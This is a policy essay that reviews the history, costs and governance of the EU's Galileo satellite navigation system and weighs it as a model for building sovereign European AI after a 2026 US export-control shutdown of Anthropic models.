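# Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, as a model for sovereign European AI

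## How satellite navigation works and why Europe wanted its own system

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. The EU built it to avoid depending on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military owns and runs and which civilians use free of charge. Service began in 2016, eight years later than planned, after a partnership with industry collapsed in 2007. People who argue about "sovereign AI" cite Galileo both as proof that Europe can build such systems and as a warning about how it builds them. Sovereign AI means AI that a state or the EU can go on using and changing without another government's permission, though authors differ on how much of the supply chain this must include. A government can withdraw that permission quickly. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable,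 a model from the American company Anthropic, in 2026 and lifted them after 19 days.

### Finding a position

Every navigation satellite broadcasts the time, a description of its orbit and a repeating code. The receiver generates a copy of the code and delays it until it matches the incoming signal. This delay is the signal's travel time, which is multiplied by the speed of light to give the distance to the satellite. A signal from a GPS satellite directly overhead, about 20,000 kilometres up, takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive. One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. A second satellite narrows this to a circle, and a third to two points, only one of which normally lies near the Earth's surface.

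Three satellites would therefore be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. It does not, and small timing errors are costly. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an error of 10 nanoseconds puts the distance out by about 3 metres and an error of one microsecond by about 300 metres. A quartz clock that runs fast by one part in a million gains a microsecond every second. The remedy is to treat the receiver's clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i* at a known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance dᵢ satisfies

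dᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

where x, y and z give the receiver's position, b is its clock error and c is the speed of light. Four unknowns call for four equations, which is why a receiver needs at least four satellites in view, as ESA's *The 30-year journey of European satellite navigation* (2025) notes. (ESA, the European Space Agency, is an intergovernmental body separate from the EU; it designs and procures Galileo's satellites.)

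The method removes only an error that is the same in all four measurements. If the satellites' clocks disagree, or if a satellite broadcasts wrong orbital data, the computed position will be wrong.

### Selective Availability

The Pentagon deliberately used this weakness to degrade the civilian GPS signal, fearing that an enemy would guide weapons with it. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites added a pseudorandom wobble to their clock signals and errors to their orbital data. Authorised users, chiefly the US military, could subtract the errors and also had an encrypted code that civilians could not use. Porteous and Kaplan give the horizontal accuracy as 101.2 metres for the civilian service and 16.4 metres for the restricted one. By the arithmetic above, a timing error of a third of a microsecond shifts a measured distance by 100 metres.

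Civilian engineers soon found a way to correct the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. Two receivers near each other have almost identical errors, so a station at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference as a correction. Surveyors also measured the signal's carrier wave, which gave them centimetre accuracy. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a nationwide correction system, which would undo the errors another part of the government was adding deliberately. The armed forces also used the civilian signal, with tens of thousands of civilian receivers in use by 1994.

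President Clinton had promised in 1996 to end the policy within a decade, and he ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), he told civilian users to expect up to ten times better accuracy. Porteous and Kaplan attribute the decision to domestic causes. Workarounds had made the degradation largely pointless, and the Air Force had learned to jam GPS in a single theatre of war without disrupting it elsewhere. Ending the policy also promised a larger market for receivers and systems, which a 1994 estimate put at $42 billion over the following decade with the policy and $64 billion without it.

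Lewis (2004) writes in *Galileo and GPS*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that the White House acted partly in response to "the threat of Galileo", because a degraded signal gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. This is plausible, but Galileo was probably a contributing cause at most. At the White House briefing that day, a Pentagon official said that his department had initiated the step and that he had ordered a road map for it in December 1998 (transcript, The American Presidency Project). The European system was still a proposal then.

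Europe's best-known complaint about GPS had thus been resolved more than five years before the first Galileo test satellite flew in December 2005. Washington kept the ability to bring the policy back for a while, but in September 2007 it announced that it would buy the next generation of GPS satellites without the feature. The US government's page on *Selective Availability* states that the country does not intend ever to use it again. After 2000 the case for Galileo had to rest on who controlled the system, because Washington was no longer withholding accuracy.

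### Three motives and a slow decision

*The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (European Court of Auditors, 2009) lists three motives for building Galileo. Politically, Europe wanted to declare an independent capability. Economically, it believed Galileo would be commercially viable and bring large benefits to the wider economy. Technologically, it wanted the most sophisticated navigation system available.

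Some of the official reasons for building Galileo were better founded than others. Günter Hein represented Germany in the group that worked on Galileo's signals and later ran ESA's department for the system's evolution. In *Europe Decides to Build Up its Own Global Satellite Navigation System*, he calls several of the official justifications misconceived or greatly exaggerated and says the economic forecasts were based more on political necessity than on analysis. He thinks two reasons were sound: breaking the GPS monopoly and putting Europe among the leaders in high-technology infrastructure.

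Europe's objections to the GPS monopoly went beyond the fear that the signal might be switched off. Lembke (2001), in *The Politics of Galileo*, records that the United States had ruled out joint ownership and control of GPS from the outset. Washington could in principle start charging for the service, and Europe would have no say in the price. GPS also gave users no real-time warning when a signal went wrong, which mattered for landing aircraft. And because the US Department of Defense in effect set the technical standards, American equipment makers had a head start. Lewis, writing from Washington, still doubted Europe's main worry, putting the likelihood of the United States shutting off GPS for Europe at "nil". He wrote that most Americans could not believe the announced motive, so they suspected a commercial one or a wish for some control over US military activity.

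Europe was slow to decide on its own system. In 1994 the European Commission proposed that Europe take up satellite navigation, and in December the Council of member states' ministers invited the Commission to begin. The first stage of the plan, EGNOS, would correct and monitor the signals of existing systems over Europe, improving GPS but still depending on it. The second would be a global civil system. A 1995 report to the US Congress and Department of Defense expressed doubt that Europe would get that far, because no single country, let alone the EU, appeared able to unite in opposition to GPS. The Commission set out options in 1998 and named the second system Galileo in February 1999. The transport ministers backed it in June, and a Council resolution of 19 July 1999 approved a definition phase of technical and feasibility studies.

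This committed little money and did not resolve a disagreement between governments. France, Italy and Spain saw Galileo as a strategic public service, while Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden stressed the market and wanted private companies involved early. The ministers put off a firm commitment in December 2000 and did not approve development until March 2002.

### What Galileo was to offer

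Galileo's open service, like civilian GPS, is free to anyone with a suitable receiver. The original plan also included a commercial service with extra encrypted signals, a safety-of-life service that would promptly warn aircraft and ships of reduced accuracy, and a search-and-rescue function that picks up distress beacons. The services have since changed, and ESA's list now includes a High Accuracy Service, which has been active since 2023 and is accurate to about 20 centimetres horizontally, and a feature that lets receivers check that the open service's navigation data are genuine.

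The Public Regulated Service is an encrypted signal for government-authorised users, such as police, emergency services and armed forces, and is designed to keep working in a crisis. Its status has been awkward from the start, because the EU presented Galileo as a civil system under civil control. According to Hein, the working formula was that the military "may use it", although the service's specification and cost were close to those of a military system. Many European armed forces at first thought the service superfluous, since they already had access to military GPS through agreements with Washington. Governments also disagreed about who could approve military use. According to *Galileo*, a paper by Nardon and Venet for the French institute Ifri, Britain wanted a unanimous EU decision, while France treated the matter as one of national sovereignty. In 2010 the Commission proposed letting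 each member state decide for itself.

### The quarrel over frequencies and the agreement of 2004

Europe could not choose Galileo's signals on its own. The radio spectrum suited to satellite navigation was almost full, as Hein (2026) explains in *Signal Design, International Diplomacy and the Birth of MBOC*, so Galileo would have to use frequencies next to those of GPS or overlapping them.

The Pentagon was planning a new encrypted military signal, the M-code, and worried that Galileo would overlap with it. The M-code puts its power in two lobes on either side of the central GPS frequency, so that in a war US forces could jam the civilian signals in the middle and go on using their own. If Galileo used the same frequencies as the M-code, US forces could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to his European counterparts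 that it was in NATO's interest to keep Galileo out of that spectrum. Lewis reports that the Americans also feared rules obliging airlines to use Galileo, Chinese participation in the project, and European defence money going to something the United States already provided.

Brussels took the letter as an attempt to stop a competitor. The Commission replied that the move gave the impression of protecting an American world monopoly on secure navigation services (*Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, Times Higher Education). The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects (*US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*, The Independent). Washington then argued that a modernised GPS made Galileo unnecessary, later that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS, and in 2003 accepted that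 it could not stop a determined Europe.

The remaining dispute was over the design of the open signal. Europe preferred a version that would give its users the best accuracy, but the United States objected that it would interfere with the M-code. Talks in Washington broke up over this point, according to *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems*, a report by CORDIS, the EU's research news service. On 25 February 2004 the two sides agreed on a narrower common signal, which the United States would also adopt for future GPS satellites. They signed the full agreement on 26 June.

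The annex to the *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011) shows how the United States and Europe divided the band. All the signals are centred on 1575.42 megahertz, but they are strongest at different distances from that centre. The distance is about 1 megahertz for Galileo's open signal, 10 for the American military's M-code and 15 for Galileo's Public Regulated Service. American forces can therefore jam the open signals of both systems without jamming the M-code.

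Receivers could now combine satellites from the two systems, and American manufacturers won a promise of equal treatment. The Europeans were not entirely satisfied with the signal, so engineers kept working on it. Hein's group in Munich developed a mixed signal that recovered some of the lost performance, and the EU and the United States adopted a design of this kind in July 2007.

Europe kept ownership of the satellites and control over their operation, but its agreement with the United States limits the signals it can use. Both sides' signals must meet classified "National Security Compatibility" criteria. Only the United States and the member states that have a security agreement with it have full access to these criteria; the Commission, the EU's executive, received more limited access. A side that wants to change its signals must notify the other, which has three months to raise concerns.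 Any concern leads to consultations on whether the new signal meets the criteria. The two sides must also keep their systems from interfering with each other, except locally in areas of military operations. These terms formally bind both sides equally, but they constrained Europe more because it had to fit its design around a military signal that the United States had already chosen.

Galileo meets the test for use in the definition of sovereign AI given above, but only partly meets the test for change. The United States cannot switch it off, although it can jam the open signal on a battlefield. Europe must consult the United States before redesigning Galileo's signals. *Council Decision (EU) 2022/1089* (2022) extended the agreement with the United States unamended for five years from 12 December 2021. That term ends on 11 December 2026, and the agreement then renews for another five years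 unless one side has given three months' notice.

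## The failed partnership, the delays and what Galileo delivers now

### A system meant to pay its way

In November 2000 the Commission estimated that the complete Galileo system would cost €3.33 billion: €80 million for studies, €1.1 billion for development and testing, and €2.15 billion for deploying all 30 satellites. Taxpayers would provide €1.8 billion of this total, and the Commission expected Galileo to need no subsidies from 2007 onward. Commercial operation would begin in 2008 and cost €220 million a year.

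The rest was to come through a public-private partnership, in which a public body and companies share a project's cost, risk and income. The Commission chose a concession, a form of partnership governments often use for roads and tunnels. A company borrows money to build the road, runs it for a fixed number of years and earns the money back from tolls or regular payments by the state.

For Galileo, ESA would first design the system and test it in orbit with two experimental and four operational satellites, at public expense. The concession holder would then buy and launch the other 26, operate Galileo for 20 years and replace ageing satellites. In March 2002 ministers decided that private investors should pay at least two-thirds of the deployment cost and the EU budget at most one-third.

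Income was the weak point because GPS and Galileo's own open service were both free. The company would have to sell the encrypted commercial signals and, above all, the Public Regulated Service for governments. According to the European Court of Auditors, planners expected about a third of potential revenue to come from the government service. The public sector would add "availability payments", a regular fee for keeping the system running regardless of how many customers it had. The negotiators' baseline was more than €9 billion in market revenue over the 20 years.

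Governments then undercut the plan by not committing as customers. Bidders wanted long-term military contracts for the secure service before they invested billions, but several member states refused because they said Galileo should stay civilian, as Barensky (2007) reported in *Galileo public-private partnership crashes to earth*. ESA's director-general, Jean-Jacques Dordain, joked that in such a partnership "each partner expects the other to pay the bill". The scheme also dated from the internet boom, when investors were eager for space ventures, but by the time bidding began the boom was over and several satellite communications ventures had failed.

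### Two bidders become one

The Galileo Joint Undertaking, a temporary body that the Commission and ESA had founded, opened the bidding in October 2003. It shortlisted three groups of companies, one of which withdrew in the summer of 2004. It could not choose between the other two because their offers contained no firm prices and too many conditions for a sound comparison. In May 2005 the two groups proposed a joint bid, and the undertaking accepted.

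The merged group had eight members, including the aerospace companies EADS, Thales and Finmeccanica and the satellite operator Inmarsat. Its formation set off a dispute between governments over who would belong to it and which countries would host the ground installations. The dispute blocked the negotiations and the technical work from July to December 2005. A former commissioner, Karel Van Miert, mediated a settlement that placed the headquarters in Toulouse, the operations headquarters in London, control centres in Germany and Italy, and further facilities in Madrid. The auditors put the cost of the stoppage and the settlement at €103 million.

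Substantive talks began in January 2006 and were mainly about who would pay if things went wrong. A staff paper published with the European Commission's *Galileo at a cross-road* (2007) shows that the companies had accepted little risk by spring 2007.

Market risk was the possibility that Galileo would not attract customers. Under the draft terms, investors would earn between 8 and 19 per cent on their equity, and the public sector would guarantee the 8 per cent even if Galileo had no revenue. The companies also expected the EU to guarantee all the senior debt, which is repaid before other debt. With both guarantees, private investors would have had hardly any chance of losing money.

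Design risk was the danger that the system the companies were to take over from ESA had a design fault. The companies argued that the planned tests in orbit were too limited to show that the design was mature. A bad design could also cause delays, poor performance and cost overruns, so the companies would not commit themselves on those either. A 10 per cent overrun, which the Commission's staff did not consider unusual, would have cost €0.8 billion to €1 billion.

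The Commission replied that the bidders were mostly the same companies that had designed the system, so they were well placed to judge it. This was a fair point, but the bidders' caution reflected a real technical risk as well as a bargaining position. Galileo relied on new kinds of atomic clock that had not yet been proven in space, and by January 2017 nine of the 72 clocks in orbit had failed. The service survived because each satellite carries four clocks.

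Another dispute concerned liability to third parties. If a faulty signal contributed to an accident, the victims might sue in any country, under any legal system, even if they had no contract with the operator. No insurance or legal model existed for this, and the companies wanted a cap on their liability.

The two sides initialled a non-binding outline in November 2006, and the talks stalled within weeks. The group wanted €1.6 billion of public money for 2007 to 2013, while the EU had planned for €1 billion. It could not give a firm price until well into 2008 and proposed to sign the contract in April 2009, more than a year after service was originally due to start. On 8 June 2007 the Council ended the negotiations, as the European Commission's *Progressing Galileo* (2007) records.

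### What the auditors found

The Commission and the auditors agreed on most of the facts but not on the main cause. In *Galileo at a cross-road*, the European Commission mainly blamed the merged group for being unable to manage the process or agree on a common position. It also conceded that expecting the private sector to carry the market risk had been a misjudgement. In Special Report 7/2009, the European Court of Auditors traced the failure further back, to a partnership that the Commission had prepared badly and that was unrealistic from the start.

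The draft terms support the auditors' account. A more disciplined group of companies might have responded faster, but it would still have faced a free competitor, an unproven design and governments unwilling to promise purchases. It would probably have asked for much the same guarantees.

The Commission had also never calculated what Galileo would cost under ordinary public procurement. Without that figure, known as a public sector comparator, nobody could tell whether private finance was good value, and once the bidders merged there was no rival offer for comparison. Two PricewaterhouseCoopers studies had recommended looking into public procurement, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. The auditors concluded that the Commission had proposed the partnership, and the Council had adopted it, to obtain a political consensus.

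Responsibility was too divided for anyone to put this right. The joint undertaking was supposed to supervise ESA's work as technical contractor, but ESA was also one of its two founders and had as many votes as the Commission on its board, which decided by consensus. The undertaking had no experience of concessions and issued its first tender documents less than eight months after it opened. The Commission had proposed a successor before the undertaking began work. Six temporary structures managed or supported the programme between 1999 and 2006.

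The undertaking kept postponing the contract by a year at a time while reporting progress, and the Commission repeated its optimistic reports. Delays and overruns were clear in 2005, but the auditors found no significant corrective action before March 2007.

The estimated cost of development and testing rose from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion, and the programme fell five years behind. The original budget had no explicit reserve, although space projects typically need one of 10 to 40 per cent. It also left out security requirements, which later added about €120 million and led to 1,000 change requests. Arguments among governments over military use, private funding and their industries' shares of the work helped delay the start of development by 29 months, at a cost of €142 million.

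The way the work was shared out did more damage. ESA follows a rule of fair return, under which each country can expect contracts roughly in proportion to what it pays in. Europe's leading space companies had formed a joint venture to act as main contractor, which left ESA with no alternative supplier. According to ESA's reports, the venture chose subcontractors to satisfy "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints rather than cost and schedule efficiency". In December 2007 ESA took over as main contractor. It expected the new arrangement to add €350 million to the cost of the project, and its own extra costs to add another €194 million. Together with the costs of the security requirements, the late start and the 2005 stoppage, these sums come to about €900 million, or most of the overrun.

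The Commission called the auditors' verdict "overly negative". It replied that the partnership was the Council's political decision, that no comparable project existed on which to base a cost comparison, and that member states sat on the undertaking's supervisory board and knew about the difficulties. It also said that the undertaking was never meant to be a strong manager, and that until early 2007 there was too little evidence to call off the talks. The Commission's account spreads the blame more fairly than the auditors' did, since governments chose the model and then fought over the work. Its defence of the preparation is weaker, because a lack of precedents was a reason to test the idea before committing to it, and the Commission's own 2007 communication had listed weak public governance among the causes of failure.

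### The public takeover

In May 2007 the Commission compared three options: continuing the talks, buying 18 satellites with public money and leaving 12 to a later concession, or buying all 30 with public money. Amounts in the table are in billions of euros.

| Option | Public budget, 2007–2013 | Total public commitment, 2007–2030 | Present value after expected revenue | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
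| Continue the talks | 2.4 | 11–12 | about 1.8 | mid-2014 |
| Buy 18 satellites | 3.0 | 10–11 | about 2.2 | end of 2013 |
| Buy all 30 | 3.4 | 9–10 | about 1.0 | end of 2012 |

Buying everything cost more at first but less in the long run. Under a concession, the public would have paid the company's interest and its investors' return as well as for the satellites, and would still have carried most of the risk. The Commission therefore recommended the third option, followed by a new concession for operations only.

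The present values depended on about €10 billion of revenue by 2030, most of it late in the period. That income has not appeared. The EU decided in 2018 to provide free of charge the high-accuracy signal it had planned to sell, and it never awarded the second concession. It pays a contractor to run the system instead.

In the autumn of 2007 the Council agreed to fund Galileo entirely with public money, some of it from unspent agricultural funds, and a regulation of July 2008 set the new terms. The larger change was in who paid and who decided, since the EU would have owned the infrastructure under the concession too. The Commission became programme manager. ESA became its purchasing agent and had to buy under EU rules, which require open competition, instead of its own rules on fair return.

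The EU divided the work into six packages, and no company could lead more than two of them. In January 2010 OHB, a mid-sized company from Bremen working with Surrey Satellite Technology in Britain, beat the much larger Astrium to an order for 14 satellites at about €40 million each. Eight more, ordered in 2012, cost a little over €30 million each. Repeat production lowers prices anyway, but a newcomer could hardly have won under the earlier arrangement.

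### Late into service

The delays continued under public control. The first two of the four validation satellites reached orbit in October 2011, and in March 2013 the four together produced the first position fix from Galileo alone. In August 2014 a Russian Soyuz rocket launched from French Guiana released the first two of OHB's satellites into an elongated orbit instead of a circular one about 23,000 kilometres up. Propellant in the rocket's upper stage had frozen because a fuel line ran too close to a cold helium pipe. ESA improved the orbit using the satellites' thrusters, but the satellites still could not join the regular constellation. Physicists later used their clocks for a precise test of general relativity, which was possible because the satellites' altitude changed during every orbit.

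By 2007 the programme was five years behind schedule, and it fell about three more years behind under public management. The Commission declared the first services open on 15 December 2016, with 18 satellites in orbit.

No official figure isolates everything spent on Galileo. The European Court of Auditors' *Use of EU space services needs an extra boost* (2021) puts investment at about €18 billion, but this includes the Earth-observation programme Copernicus. Budgets for just Galileo and EGNOS, the system that corrects GPS signals over Europe, add up to about €13 billion to the end of 2020 and €22 billion to the end of 2027, in the prices of each period. Public bodies had committed about €2.5 billion of this by 2007, and the EU then budgeted €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, €7.1 billion for 2014 to 2020 and €9 billion for 2021 to 2027.

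The three EU budgets since 2007 have allocated about €19.5 billion to satellite navigation, roughly twice what the Commission had forecast for the whole period to 2030. Part of the difference is for a second generation of satellites, which the forecast did not include.

### Who uses it

Galileo performs well. Its specified accuracy was 2 to 5 metres, and a receiver that uses two of its frequencies under an open sky is now typically off by a metre or two.

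Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that more than 4.5 billion devices use Galileo (*Satellites shape security and commerce as EU intensifies space investments*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Most of these devices combine it with GPS and other systems, so the number indicates how widely Galileo is available rather than how many people would notice if it stopped.

Galileo spread mainly through receiver chips, so phone buyers did not have to choose it or even know about it. Around 2016 the big chipmakers began to support Galileo routinely, because extra satellites make positioning more accurate between tall buildings and the common frequency agreed with Washington in 2004 keeps the added cost low.

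EU law helped too. Since 2018 new car models have had to carry an emergency-call device that can receive Galileo, which created demand. Since 2022 smartphones sold in the EU have had to be able to use Galileo to send a caller's location to the emergency services. Most leading models already complied by then, so the rule probably did little more than secure the support that the market had produced.

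The economic return is harder to establish. The European Court of Auditors (2021) found that the EU had no comprehensive strategy for promoting the use of its space services and no statistical framework for reliably measuring their benefits.

In July 2019 Galileo's positioning and timing services failed for about a week. Equipment that calculates the satellites' orbits and clock corrections had malfunctioned, and the fault affected both control centres, so having a second centre did not help. Only the relay of distress signals continued. Few people noticed, because their phones kept working with other systems, including the American GPS. Likewise, a receiver that can use both Galileo and GPS is now much less exposed to a failure or withdrawal of GPS than it was before 2016.

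### Independence and its limits

Europe now has satellites, clocks, control centres and an encrypted government signal that the United States cannot switch off. It has been less independent in launching the satellites. Russian Soyuz rockets carried 16 of the first 28, but Russia withdrew Soyuz from French Guiana after invading Ukraine in 2022. At the time, Europe's Ariane 5 had no flights to spare and its successor, Ariane 6, was years late.

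The EU therefore paid SpaceX, reportedly €180 million, to launch four Galileo satellites from Florida in April and September 2024. It first had to agree with the United States on how to protect the satellites' classified equipment on American soil. Galileo returned to a European rocket in December 2025, when an Ariane 6 launched the next pair. The gap in European launches delayed replacements and spares, and a longer one would have reduced the number of working satellites. The service was not interrupted, because the satellites already in orbit kept working.

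Galileo's independence limits the role of countries outside the EU, as Britain found after voting to leave. British companies had built the first test satellite and the navigation payloads of OHB's satellites, and the government put Britain's contribution at £1.2 billion. The Commission ruled that a non-member could not be involved in the secure parts of the Public Regulated Service. It offered to negotiate access to the service's signal, but not a role in designing or controlling it. In late 2018 the British government decided not to rely on the service for defence or critical infrastructure. It set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, then dropped the plan in 2020. Britons still use Galileo's open signal, much as Europeans used GPS before it, with no control over the system.

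Ownership also doesn't protect the open signal from jamming. The signal shares a frequency with GPS, so a cheap jammer can drown out both at once. The next satellites should be somewhat harder to disrupt. In January 2021 the Commission awarded contracts worth €1.47 billion for 12 second-generation satellites, six from Airbus and six from Thales Alenia Space. They will have direct links to each other and antennas that operators can reconfigure in orbit. The first were due in space by the end of 2024, but the programme missed that date. The EU is also adding satellites in low Earth orbit, where the shorter distance allows a stronger signal on the ground.

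## The argument that Europe should do for AI what it did with Galileo

The argument from Galileo to AI has four premises:

1. Europe depends on a service that a foreign government can degrade or withdraw.
2. Treaties, a choice of suppliers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, do not protect Europe well enough.
3. A European system is worth having even if the foreign one stays better or cheaper.
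4. Europe can deliver such a system.

If all four premises hold, Europe should build its own AI models and the chips, data centres and electricity supply needed to run them. Galileo's history is most relevant to whether Europe can deliver such a project. The other premises depend on what Washington does and how people use AI, and in those areas AI resembles satellite navigation in some ways but not others.

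### Who makes the comparison

Few authors mention Galileo when they argue about European AI, and those who do say little about it. Giorgos Verdi brings it up near the end of *Get over your X*, a European Council on Foreign Relations plan for relying less on American technology. He argues that Europe made concessions to the United States over Galileo and still got its own system, so it could bargain in the same way over chips, cloud computing and AI. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, counts Galileo's delays and extra cost among the reasons to doubt the EU's plans for AI Factories and Gigafactories, data centres built partly with public money. Jindal's *Border Control at the AI Frontier* only lists Galileo, along with the Ariane rocket and the Rafale fighter, among projects through which France sought independence from American technology.

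Other papers make a similar argument from different precedents. Bria, Timmers and Gernone's *EuroStack* (2025) calls for €300 billion over ten years for European technology from chips to AI, and credits earlier industrial policy for Airbus and the chip designer ARM. Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* calls for an "Airbus for AI", with public funding and commercial management. CFG's *CERN for AI* takes the European particle-physics laboratory as its model. In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" (quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Galileo was built on the same reasoning, though she does not name it in the quoted passage.

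*Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, by Grimm and a colleague, cites a precedent that supports the sceptics. Quaero, a Franco-German attempt to build a rival to Google, began in 2005. The Germans left to start their own project, Theseus, and both had ended by 2013.

Airbus has to win customers who could buy from Boeing, and CERN does research, whereas Galileo is a service that taxpayers fund indefinitely and users get free. Anyone who proposes Galileo as a model for AI is in effect proposing a permanent public expense, which is a larger commitment than helping a company get established.

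### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 belonged to the same class as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because it was unusually good at finding software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to make it fit for general use.

On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality on shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic's less capable models kept running.

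The officials were reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported one that worked on Fable 5. Anthropic answered that the technique unlocked a cyber capability in one specific context and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce comparable results. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, reports that every model Anthropic later tested could produce the same demonstration.

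Allied governments had no warning. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The EU also appealed to the White House, since Anthropic could not lift the order. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions. On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved organisations, and on 1 July, 19 days after the order, it re-released Fable 5 with additional filters against jailbreaks. GMF links the re-release to these filters, not to European diplomacy.

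In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left took the shutdown as a lesson in dependence. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI with electricity and said that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Many calls for action focused on Mistral, the French company closest to being a European rival to the American laboratories. In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, described Europe as a "digital colony between two AI empires". To remedy this, he wanted the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain.

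### Whether the order was aimed at Europe

Many of these politicians spoke of a "kill switch" against Europe. The law professor Christakis thinks they misread the event. In *The Anthropic episode*, he describes the order as a contested safety measure that officials carried out with the wrong legal tool. The officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. To compel the company, they needed a law, and none clearly allowed them to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

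Christakis reviews the possible legal powers. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. No agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. Export controls were ready to use, but they apply only to foreigners, including those inside the United States, where showing a foreigner controlled technology counts as an export. The distinction between Americans and foreigners therefore probably came from the statute, though in practice Americans lost access to the models too.

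This is convincing about the motive, but the first premise is about what Washington can do, and Christakis accepts that one government's decision withdrew the models from everyone. The motive matters more when choosing a remedy, because agreed procedures and advance notice might prevent another hasty safety order but would do little against a government that wanted to apply pressure.

Verdi gives examples of such pressure. American officials threatened to cut Ukraine off from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, during negotiations over minerals. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him. American measures aimed at other countries can also harm Europe. The Biden administration, in its last weeks, limited the number of AI chips that many EU countries could import, mainly to keep chips from reaching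 China. The Trump administration later dropped the rule.

The June order was harsher than Selective Availability, which only degraded a signal. The order took two models away entirely, almost without notice, though for a much shorter time. Europe decided to build Galileo although Washington had never cut it off from GPS. With AI, a cutoff has already happened, so the first premise has better evidence than it did for satellite navigation.

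But the dependence was shallower. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, notes that GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable 5, stayed available. American models, unlike American cloud services, were also not yet deeply embedded in European public administration or critical infrastructure. He expected the short-term economic damage to be modest, and the quick restoration of access supports this view. A similar order would do more harm after several more years of adoption.

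A closer equivalent of Selective Availability would be a weaker model for foreigners. Verdi considers this possible because President Trump has said that F-47 fighter jets sold to allies will be downgraded. The technique already exists. Porteous and Kaplan describe how Fable passes certain questions about biology and hacking to a less capable model. Foreign users might find such a downgrade hard to prove. Anyone with a receiver at a surveyed point could measure the error in a GPS signal, but there is no fixed reference for measuring the quality of an AI model's answers.

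### Buying, bargaining and mixing suppliers

Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) proposed that France and Europe develop their own capacity for research on the most advanced AI models. The council also wanted enough compute for European developers, so that new data centres would not serve only American companies. It called for policies to create a European market and recruit engineers from abroad.

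Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, took the same side in "Build or surrender", an essay he published on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026 (Cornelißen, *Mistral-Chef*, 2026). Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, sets out his reasoning. European companies already pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year. The internet ran on open protocols that nobody owned, whereas a model's owner can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it. Mensch also argues that frontier laboratories keep researchers in Europe, and that companies which feed industrial data into foreign models give away much of its value. In November he told EU leaders that Europe had the talent and now needed speed, money and coordination (ifeng, *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局*, 2026).

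Mensch sells the product he wants Europe to back, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make him wrong. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees that Europe needs its own models (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Von der Leyen has moved away from that view, saying in September 2026 that Europe could gain a great deal from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic and would build applications on models bought from others.

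Europe has several ways to reduce the risk without building its own AI, including an agreement with Washington. GMF proposes a transatlantic working group that would settle disputes over access to frontier models before they led to shutdowns. That could have helped in June, when the trouble seems to have come from haste. But Europe's experience with GPS suggests that such an agreement is hard to get while Europe depends entirely on the US, since Washington negotiated seriously only when Europe was set on having its own system.

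Europe could also make American AI companies more dependent on it. Shamir observes that American laboratories are so short of compute that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a competitor. If these laboratories needed European data centres as well as European customers, they would have more reason to resist restrictions that cut Europe off. Grimm makes a similar point about customers, citing Nvidia's lobbying for permission to sell chips to China because the market there is so large.

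This leverage is real but indirect. American companies must obey American law wherever their servers are, as Verdi stresses, and the June order applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. A data centre in Sweden would not have provided an exemption from the order. Grimm adds that the EU might bargain badly as a bloc, because its eastern members rely on American troops and could give in.

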